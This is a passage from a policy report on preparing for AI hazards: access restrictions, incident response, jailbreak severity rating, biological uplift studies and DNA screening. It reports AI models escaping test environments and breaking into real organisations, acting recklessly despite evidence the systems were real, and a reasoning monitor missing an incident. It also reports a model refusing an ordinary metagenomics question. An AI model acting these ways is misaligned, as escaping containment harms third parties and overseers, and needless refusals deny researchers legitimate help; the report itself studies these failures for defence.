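On June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), so it announced the same day that it was removing both models for everyone.

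The government acted after learning of the Amazon researchers' bypass, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any problems.

Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. If so, the withdrawal did little to hinder attackers. But the directive did not detail the government's concern, so Anthropic was responding to what it believed the concern to be. The company also had a strong commercial interest in reversing the withdrawal.

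Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. It argued that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, DIGIT reported. The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

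The episode showed that a developer can quickly switch off a model on its own servers, which nobody can do with a model people have downloaded. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, which stayed online. But the company did not know its users' nationalities, so it could not remove only those covered by the order and keep serving Americans.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig similarly advises companies to evaluate whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. This would take little extra work for a restricted tier with a few thousand users, since the developer already checks who they are. For a public service, it would mean collecting identity documents from hundreds of millions of people, who would all give up some privacy so that the company could respond more precisely in a rare emergency.

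The order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks or more. If the government's only concern was the bypass, cutting them off achieved nothing, because Glasswing members were already using the model without its cyber safeguards. If the developer and the government had agreed in advance on how to suspend one tier at a time, those users might have kept their access.

### What a head start is worth

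Like weight security, restricting access helps only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, but legitimate users pay for the restriction as long as it lasts. Let b be the harm it prevents each month, c the value that legitimate users lose each month, and L the number of months until a comparable model is available without effective safeguards. If the restriction lasts d months, and d is at least L, its net benefit is

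bL − cd

Suppose, for illustration, that b is 5, c is 2 and L is 6. A six-month restriction then has a net benefit of 18. Extending it to 12 months reduces the net benefit to 6, because the last six months prevent no harm. A restriction longer than 15 months does more harm than good. If a comparable model appears after two months, a six-month restriction has a net loss of 2.

Anthropic's June forecast of six to twelve months gives a rough range for L. OpenAI already had a competing cyber model but was also limiting access to vetted users, so its model did not end the head start. The head start could end for everyone if a single developer published the weights of a comparable model.

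The formula leaves out the lasting benefit of fixing software. The size of that benefit depends on how quickly people install the fixes, and Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them. CyberScoop cites a joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP that concluded defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI. The 10,000 flaws that Glasswing's partners found are therefore a poor measure of its success. The number they fixed before attackers had similar models would be much more informative.

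In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for groups that patch and secure open-source software, much of which is maintained by volunteers. The credits pay for a model's work, but there may still be too few people to check the patches.

### Who gets the advantage

Tiered access gives AI companies power over other people's businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm with early access may build products its competitors cannot match. Axios also points out that the arrangement lets the companies make money from their most dangerous models while keeping them restricted, at a time when both were considering selling shares to the public.

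The main defence is that opening the model to every security firm at once would also have opened it to attackers, and withholding it from everyone would have left the flaws in place. Anthropic's October rules made access fairer by publishing what applicants need to show and letting individuals into the lowest tier. But the company still decides who gets access, and a rejected applicant's next step is to reapply to the same company. New firms are at a disadvantage because many will lack a year of registration or past clients. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. That body could also make the access decisions, which would answer much of the criticism.

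Biologists, by contrast, complained that they had no programme to apply to when Fable 5 launched with their field almost entirely blocked. Those affected included people who work on preventing outbreaks. In *Five Things*, the biodefence newsletter writer mattsbiodefense (2026) criticised the "super-sensitive safeguards" and described a test in which general biologists using Mythos matched specialists. The general biologists finished in 16 hours what would have taken an estimated 72.5 working days. If the model saves close to that much time in everyday research, each month of waiting delays a lot of useful work.

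### Preparing to restrict access, and doing it

Building the access system in advance is close to no-regret for a large developer. Business customers want to control what their employees can do with a model, identity checks help against fraud, and being able to withdraw a model is useful if the model turns out to have any serious fault. Writing vetting rules for a field before a model becomes dangerous there is low-regret, since it mainly takes some experts' time and could have shortened the biologists' wait.

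Actually restricting a model is more of a gamble. If the feared ability turns out to be harmless, or attackers can already get it elsewhere, legitimate users will have waited for nothing and some firms will have gained an unfair lead from early access. Vetting also does little against loss of control, because a model can misbehave even when its user is honest. Limiting the number of users may make such problems easier to notice before the model is released more widely.

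When tests leave real doubt about a model's abilities, a developer has good reason to start with a small group, because it can lift a restriction at any time but cannot undo the attacks that an early public release makes possible. The developer should also set a date for reviewing the restriction, and bring that date forward if a comparable model becomes freely available. Otherwise, a company that profits from selling scarce access has little reason to lift the restriction quickly.

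## Incident reporting and response teams

Security, monitoring and vetting will sometimes fail, and someone must then find out what happened, stop it and warn the people affected. A company or government can set up a team for this before it knows which hazard to expect, because the first hours after a theft, an attack or a serious malfunction are much alike. The smallest such team is an incident desk with a few staff.

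### The steps of a response

Suppose a monitoring system at an AI company flags a customer who seems to be trying to grow a dangerous pathogen. An analyst reads the conversations, decides the alarm is genuine and reports it to the incident desk, which rates how serious it is. A manager named in advance decides what to do, and engineers suspend the account and preserve its records. The company informs the police and health officials. Afterwards, staff work out why the filter missed the customer's earlier questions.

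The order is the same whether a customer is attacking a hospital's computers or a model has escaped its test environment with no customer involved, but different people do the skilled work.

| Step | What any team can do | Biological | Cyber | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Keep logs, check alarms | Biologists judge the requests | Security analysts recognise an intrusion | Researchers study the model's actions and reasoning |
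| Report | Run one duty line with one form | Police and health agencies | National cyber agency | Often no obvious agency |
| Severity rating | Ask how many people are at risk and if the harm is spreading | Would the plan work in a laboratory? | How many systems have the same weakness? | What can the model reach, and is it still acting? |
| Decision | Name one person and a deputy | Health officials choose public measures | System owners choose what to disconnect | The developer decides, unless a government can order a shutdown |
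| Containment | Suspend access, preserve records | Secure materials, trace and treat patients | Isolate machines, install fixes | Stop every running copy |
| Notice | Keep contact lists up to date | Hospitals and the public | Owners of affected systems | Owners of any system the model reached |
| Lessons | Write a timeline, assign repairs | Revise the pathogen filter | Look for similar flaws | Find out why the model acted as it did |

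Specialists matter most during containment. Closing a user's account does not stop a pathogen that is already growing, so the AI company soon hands a biological incident over to outside specialists. If the model itself is the danger, its developer may be the only organisation that understands it well enough to stop it, but it may also have the most to lose from admitting the problem.

Developers also see most of the early signs. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calls this detection asymmetry, where the developer sees only the warning and outsiders see only the harm that follows. One of the paper's test cases involves a user whose violent conversations OpenAI's systems had flagged. OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting. If that account is right, the detection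 systems worked and the failure was in reporting.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, models from several companies broke into real organisations' systems while being tested on hacking. Account bans and identity checks could not have helped, because no customer had misused the models, but the companies still needed almost every step in the table.

OpenAI's models escaped a test environment over the weekend of July 11 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it on its own systems and was already reconstructing events when OpenAI made contact, SiliconANGLE reports. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) adds that Hugging Face had help from a Chinese AI model running on its own machines. Hugging Face published an account of the attack on July 16. OpenAI did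 not say its models were responsible until July 21, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

OpenAI had earlier chances to act, because it saw warning signs weeks before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, and Axios dates one step of that intrusion to July 19. If the date is right, agents were still finding weaknesses in the test environment more than a week after the attack on Hugging Face.

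OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on July 23 and halted all cyber tests the same day. It found three incidents the next day, contacted the affected organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. By then it had reached only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

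Detection had taken far longer, as the earliest of those incidents happened in April, about three months before anyone at Anthropic knew of it. A fourth, from January, came to light only in August, when staff were gathering records for an outside investigation by METR. The first search, of about 141,000 test runs, had missed it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no further cases as serious.

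An ordinary safeguard with no connection to AI worked much faster. When one Claude model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public registry of Python programs, the registry's automated security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run it.

Both companies had to correct their first accounts. By the end of July, OpenAI had found that its models had affected more organisations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). Anthropic's July account described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had been told they were in a simulation. In September, after closer study, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly. If it had closed the case in July, it might have fixed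 only the test environment and not the models' behaviour.

That later work needed specialists, because an incident desk could have collected the records and still drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. A monitor that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour, but one that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI case because, based on that reasoning, it classified the environment as simulated.

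The response also disrupted other work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and some higher-risk training for several weeks. Anthropic now expects outside testers to verify that the test environment is sealed, tell the model which systems are off limits, and monitor each run live. Sealing the environment is not enough, because testers sometimes give a model internet access on purpose, as the UK AI Security Institute had in a separate incident it reported on August 4.

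### When AI finds a software flaw

AI could also cause an emergency without breaking into anything. Suppose researchers use AI models to audit software that many websites depend on, and find a critical flaw. If news of the flaw leaks before a fix is ready, attackers may find it too, and website owners have to decide whether to go offline until they can install the fix.

The researchers would need a private channel to the software's maintainers, who would need a quick way to distribute a fix. Each website would need someone with the authority to take part of it offline. Chatham House points out that channels between technical experts mattered in the response to WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware outbreak, because they can work outside normal diplomacy. These preparations don't depend on AI having found the flaw, so they would be useful even if no AI hazard appeared.

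### Rating a jailbreak

When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, the two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and had no common way to measure it. After the model returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes, add up the scores and convert the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

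| Axis | Question for cyber misuse | Use in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Needs a new baseline and more weight on novices |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task does it work on? | Should measure how many steps towards one weapon it covers |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack? | Needs separate scores for prompting and laboratory work |
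| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | Carries over almost unchanged |

A jailbreak that gives attackers no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before then would have been serious, but one that did so today would get a zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. The total score sets a minimum level, which raters can raise if, for instance, no quick fix exists or attackers could combine the jailbreak with another.

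The draft gives its highest capability score to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts. But in biology, Anthropic's 2025 safeguards were meant for a model that helps people with only basic scientific training, so biologists would have to rewrite the capability axis before using it.

Breadth scores could mislead them too. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero for breadth, but an equally narrow one that reliably gave instructions for a single highly contagious virus could be catastrophic. Scores for ease of weaponization could also be misleading. A model can often carry out a cyberattack itself, whereas growing and spreading a pathogen takes physical work, so a biological jailbreak could score low even if it removed the main obstacle for someone who already had a laboratory.

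Raters could not have used the scale for the break-ins during testing, because nobody had jailbroken those models. Their developers had removed the safeguards to measure what the models could do. A response team therefore also needs a way to rate the incident itself.

### Three sets of preparations

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about rogue AI. In four sessions, participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. They wanted three things in place beforehand: experts who could quickly analyse the attack, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan. An exercise can't show that these would work, but the Hugging Face case supports the concern about attribution. The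 victim took ten days to learn whose models were responsible, even though the developer was an American company that was prepared to say so.

An earlier RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear threshold for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommended agreed warning signs, regular drills at AI companies, and containment measures that staff can use quickly.

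The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, put more weight on legal powers in *Preparing for AI security incidents* (2025). Nathan Gevao of the law firm Burges Salmon summarises the proposals in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The government should be able to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to a model during a crisis. Companies would also report serious incidents and take part in regular exercises. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that without new laws, officials might reach for levers in an emergency and find "that they're not really attached to anything".

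Gomez and colleagues worked on the narrower problem of when to involve other countries. They reduced 27 possible considerations to eight criteria and arranged them in a flowchart. Users first check that AI played a part and that the incident is in scope. They then escalate immediately if the incident involves expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, theft of a dangerous model's weights, or a system that has evaded its developer's control. For any other incident, they consider its links to other incidents, how severe the harm is, whether the harm crosses borders or can be reversed, and whether the incident was a near miss. The result is an international response, an alert or no action.

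The researchers tried the criteria on ten documented cases. Five warranted escalation, two an alert and three no action. One of those three was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, with no confirmed AI involvement. Police had good reason to act anyway, and an AI desk could have helped by asking developers to check the suspects' accounts. The result depends on what is known at the time, so the case should be reopened if those checks find evidence of AI use.

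The immediate triggers matter because confirming harm takes time. Under these criteria, the escape of OpenAI's models would have justified escalation as soon as the company discovered it, without waiting for Hugging Face to establish the damage. Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify because its models went through a connection left open by mistake and kept working on their assigned task.

Gomez and colleagues leave out the attacker's intent because responders can rarely establish it at the start, but RAND's participants thought they had to know who was behind the attack. Each position suits different decisions. A government can warn its allies and disconnect machines without knowing who is responsible, but it should not retaliate against China based on a guess.

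Each set of preparations would fail without parts of the others. Good criteria help officials decide when to raise the alarm but give them no power over a company. A minister with emergency powers but no technical staff could easily shut down the wrong system.

### Who can order a shutdown

American proposals differ on which agency should lead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Department of Homeland Security is best placed to lead preparations for AI emergencies, because it already coordinates protection of critical infrastructure. CSET suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could receive sensitive reports and pass them on. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, wants CAISI to be the lead agency for AI risks. The two roles could be compatible, but a company whose model has escaped needs to know which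 agency to call first.

Two days after OpenAI's July disclosure, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let Homeland Security order them to do so (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Triggers include at least 10 deaths, at least $100 million in damage, or a model's attempt to evade a shutdown order (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*). The first two apply only after the harm has happened.

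Such an order works only while the developer still controls the model. Many participants in RAND's exercise thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread as widely as they had in the scenario. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. For the second kind, the useful spending is on making society's systems harder for an AI to attack before an incident happens. Much of that work is ordinary cybersecurity, which also protects against human criminals.

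Emergency powers are easy to write into law but can do a lot of damage when officials use them badly. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that even defenders can lose access. Requiring a review of each order within days would limit the damage.

### Whether a response team pays for itself

The team itself is cheap. As a hypothetical example, 20 people at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, at most a thousandth of what Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost. A large AI company also deals with outages, stolen credentials and software flaws every year, so the team would have work even if no dangerous capability appeared. The pauses in testing and training cost much more, but they happen only after an incident or a false alarm.

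A response team's skills decay without practice. A submission to the UK Parliament on a cyber resilience bill argued that organisations must practise their plans under realistic conditions, because a plan can be documented and still not work. Handling everyday faults gives a team practice in logging, communication and repair, but not in tracing an outbreak or stopping a model that resists shutdown. For those, it needs drills with outside specialists, whose time is already scarce.

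Reports are also of little use if the recipient can't act on them. A reporting desk without the authority to halt a test may only be able to record a problem as it continues. If the reporting rules are too broad, minor reports can bury the serious ones, as Gomez and colleagues warn. Mengesha and colleagues ranked coordination first among government capabilities, but they assumed that the later steps would succeed.

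A small response team is close to a no-regret investment for a large developer if it has complete logs, current contact lists and the authority to stop a test at any hour. A government can get much the same value by adding AI specialists to an existing cyber agency. A separate national team that handles only AI catastrophes is a riskier investment, because it could go years without a real case. Shutdown powers need separate justification because their main drawback is the risk of misuse, which a small budget does not reduce.

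## Safeguards built for one hazard, and when to buy them anyway

Some of the strongest protections against a biological attack or a wave of hacking have little to do with AI companies. Suppliers can screen DNA orders, health agencies can look for new viruses in sewage, governments can stockpile masks, and programmers can repair old software. Each measure mainly protects against one AI hazard. But natural outbreaks and ordinary criminals already exist, so the money may be well spent even if AI never makes either problem worse.

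Measures inside a model, such as a filter for questions about pathogens, have no such second use. The value of any biological measure also depends on whether AI can help people make weapons, which researchers have begun to test in laboratories.

### Can AI help a beginner make a virus?

Uplift is how much better people do with AI than without it. Early studies found little uplift. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI test of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant advantage over the internet in planning a biological threat. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model.

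Those studies tested written plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 people with little laboratory experience as they worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants received no instructions or list of materials to order. Their tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that is a standard tool in gene therapy.

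Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. The closest to significance was growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but AI could still have doubled the success rate. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

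AI helped far more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of tasks. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. The models often did better still when working alone, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance.

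A common explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from practice at the bench. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was also to blame. They reread the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from a task that involved joining DNA fragments. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right fragments, but many of them had requested several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right fragments and method in their last attempt. Of those, 12 succeeded, a 41% success rate at the hands-on step and about twice what the original count implied.

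Some of the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the lab work anyway. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well show more uplift. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) add in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Both groups include staff of SecureBio, a nonprofit that also raises money for defences against such attacks.

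The newest trial, from November 2026, was small and assessed only written plans. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus that could be used as a weapon. Some used its new model, Beam, and others used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Reviewers looked for 14 elements that a workable plan would need. The results were not statistically significant, but the comparison was well chosen because the added danger of a release depends on what people can already download.

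Beginners may also be the wrong people to test. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. A lack of bench skills held the novices back, but trained scientists already have those skills.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a repeat trial found fivefold uplift. On that forecast, half of the doubled risk would exist without AI. A measure that works equally well against every attacker would therefore keep about half its value against deliberate or accidental outbreaks even if AI never helped anyone.

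### Checking DNA orders

To build a virus from scratch, someone needs its genetic sequence, which is often free online, and matching DNA, which companies make to order. Companies that screen orders compare each one with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites evidence that leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from commercially made DNA, but the user still has to get the DNA.

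IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) finds DNA a more promising point of intervention than any of more than 200 others, from pipettes to safety cabinets. A supplier can infer a great deal about a buyer's purpose from an order for part of the smallpox genome, but nothing from an order for pipettes. Only about 200 companies make gene-length DNA, and roughly 70% are in the United States, China or the European Union.

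Free software can check the sequences. Checking customers costs more, although IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the price from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer. The research that screening delays or drives abroad may be a larger loss than the price of the checks. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) includes that loss and still finds a net benefit for each of three policies.

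| EU policy | Estimated net benefit per year |
|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €193 million |
| A condition of EU research funding | €1.1 billion |
| A legal requirement for everyone | €4.6 billion |

The legal requirement would avoid €6 of losses for every €1 spent. A British estimate cited by IFP is £3.50 for every £1. Both figures depend on guesses about rare disasters, and nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. Sentinel Bio, a donor to the EU study, also funds biosecurity work.

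Still, the ratios leave a wide margin for error. The EU rule would break even with one-sixth of its expected benefits, and the British one with about 30%. RAND also counts accidents, which can happen without AI. Screening is therefore probably no-regret for society, though not for each supplier.

The legal requirement does so much better than voluntary guidance because an attacker turned away by one company can try another. IFP modelled this and found that raising coverage from 10% to 20% of companies achieves almost nothing, while protection improves quickly once coverage passes 50–60%. IFP wants more than 80% of companies to be screening by 2030. The share of orders screened can be much higher than the share of companies that screen, because a few big suppliers may handle most orders. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from an American advocacy group, cites an estimate that only 20%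 of orders go unscreened, but an attacker still has plenty of choice if many small suppliers do not screen. IFP's essay gives a first-hand account of having a fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions.

Partial coverage can still deter people who don't know which companies screen. IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars carried one. IFP therefore opposes publishing a list of suppliers that screen, because attackers could use it to find those that don't.

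The software is quick to install, so most of the lead time is political. Suppliers have screened voluntarily for more than a decade without closing the gap. A January bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would require every company that sells to American customers to screen, with audits and simulated attacks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

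AI could also weaken screening by redesigning a dangerous protein so that its DNA no longer resembles anything on the list. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) describes a test of four screening programs whose makers had updated them to catch such redesigns. Two reliably detected redesigned sequences in pieces as short as 50 DNA letters, and upgrades improved the other two. For now, an attacker has little need to redesign a protein because some suppliers do not screen at all.

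### Early warning and stockpiles

Most medical tests look for one particular virus, so they can miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, including that of viruses nobody has described. Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes that the United States spend up to $100 million a year on it. Health officials would take nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports, test aircraft wastewater at six, and sequence samples from patients who tested negative for known infections. Grimm's simulations suggest that the swabs could reveal a new respiratory virus before it had infected 0.015% of air travellers.

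The monitoring system would take two to three years to build. It would keep most of its value even if AI never contributed to an outbreak, because it would also track seasonal infections and catch new natural ones. If catching a pandemic early saved $100 billion, a system costing $100 million a year would pay for itself by catching one every thousand years. Grimm works for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which develops this kind of monitoring, so the proposal may overstate the benefit, but the system would be worth buying even if the overstatement were large.

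An outbreak warning is much less useful when it arrives late. SecureBio needs fourteen days to turn a sample into a usable result, and the OpenAI Foundation has given it $17.2 million to cut that to three. If cases double every three days, an outbreak caught eleven days sooner is about a thirteenth of the size. Most of the improvement should come from faster transport and laboratory routines, not new science. A system that could protect a whole country would cost considerably more than this grant.

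Early detection also achieves little unless people can protect themselves. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call for larger national reserves of respirators and medicines, factories kept ready to make more, and advance orders for antiviral drugs that work on many viruses. They also recommend large trials of ways to clean indoor air, such as a form of ultraviolet light.

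A respirator filters out an engineered virus as well as a natural one. Stockpiling vaccine against one virus would repeat the mistake of Britain's pandemic planners, who prepared mainly for influenza. Stored goods also deteriorate, so a reserve has a running cost. Keeping a factory ready avoids some of that waste, because the government pays in advance for the slow work of setting up production and makes the product only after a warning. Fist and colleagues put the cost of early warning at $80 million a year but give no figure for the reserves, so it is hard to tell how large a reserve would be worth having.

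Medicines take the longest. The COVID-19 vaccine had the fastest rollout in history, yet IFP notes that poorer countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. A government that starts work on medicines only when an engineered virus appears will have to rely on masks and clean air for a long time.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

AI developers can also remove hazardous material from the training data, such as papers on making viruses more contagious. A model that never learned this material cannot simply recite it, even if a user gets past the classifiers or a thief copies the weights. Data filtering is therefore one of the few safeguards against biological misuse that stay with an open-weight model after its release.

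A user could get around this protection by pasting in the missing papers, letting the model search for them, or training a downloaded copy on them. A capable model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from the biology it did learn. Fist and colleagues suggest intervening earlier, by testing restricted access to the small part of pathogen data most likely to help an attacker. Making that data harder to find would reduce how much developers need to remove and how much attackers could add back.

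Developers have to decide on data filtering before training starts, since applying it fully to a finished model means training it again. Sorting the text takes work, and the model may end up less useful to biologists. If AI never becomes useful for making weapons, filtering will have brought almost no benefit to make up for these drawbacks.

Biology filters on a model's answers are just as little use if a different danger emerges, and they can get in the way of other defences. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, September 2026) describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 about a chemical treatment used when sequencing patient samples. The treatment breaks open human cells so that laboratories can remove their DNA and see any pathogen more clearly. Claude refused on biosecurity grounds. Open-weight models answered the same question, one of them for five cents. The test was informal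 and used a single question, but that question concerned metagenomics, the method that pathogen early warning depends on.

### Repairing software in bulk

Defenders could also use AI to repair software on a much larger scale than they do now, and Fist and colleagues describe two projects for doing so. Operation Patchlight would be a three-year national effort, more ambitious than Anthropic's Project Glasswing, that gives AI tools and free computing power to defenders of critical infrastructure so they can repair open-source software. The Great Refactor would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors, and would finish the most important libraries before 2030. Unlike patching, which removes known flaws one by one, translation can remove a whole class of flaws, including those nobody has found.

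Fixing software flaws would be worthwhile even if AI hacking stopped improving, because ordinary criminals exploit the same flaws. Fist and colleagues expect the code translation project to save billions of dollars in cybersecurity costs. More secure software should also hinder an escaped model, so patching is less specific to one hazard than it first appears. However, programmers have to check that the translated code still works.

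The lead time is a bigger problem than the price. Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese and open-weight models trail the leading American ones by about eight months, so they expected Chinese organisations to have models with the hacking skills of Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, about four months after they wrote. A three-year programme would miss that date but still help against every later model. Fist and colleagues also suggest that the government might not have restricted Claude Fable if software had been more secure and patched faster. If so, resilience lets developers release more capable models safely and reduces the need for controls on the models themselves.

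### A hazard that OpenAI stopped tracking

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion gives some idea of what remains when a developer prepares for a hazard and then drops it. The company's policy for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, originally covered four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI graded each from low to critical.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company would now track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons down to a list of subjects for research, but left persuasion off that list too. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi called this a change they were "definitely not okay with". Fortune (2025)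 quotes Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

OpenAI said it would still handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The investigations proved useful the following year, when OpenAI banned the accounts behind the Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. Investigators could do that work whether or not the framework listed persuasion.

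The tests and the grading scale lost most of their purpose, because a high score no longer triggered anything under the framework. This was probably a small financial loss, since writing a test costs far less than securing a data centre. The lost commitment may matter more, because if a future model turned out to be far more persuasive than any person, the framework would have no persuasion rules requiring stronger safeguards before its release. Running the old tests on each new model would cost little and keep open the option of restoring those rules.

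### When everyone can get the model

Most general safeguards are meant to keep dangerous models away from the wrong people. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that this gets harder even if policy never changes. After one company demonstrates a capability, better hardware and algorithms and the spread of knowledge make it cheaper to reproduce. More groups then find it worth acquiring, so the government has more of them to watch, and enforcement can eventually require more than the government can sustain.

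Export controls and limits on renting computing power raise the cost, but they only buy time. A simple calculation shows how much. Suppose the cost of reproducing a capability halves every h months and a control multiplies it by m. The control then delays a given buyer by

T = h × log₂(m)

If the cost halves every eight months (an invented figure), a control that quadruples it gains 16 months, and one that raises it sixteenfold gains 32. Pathogen early warning takes two to three years to build, so a government that waited for its controls to weaken before starting would probably be too late.

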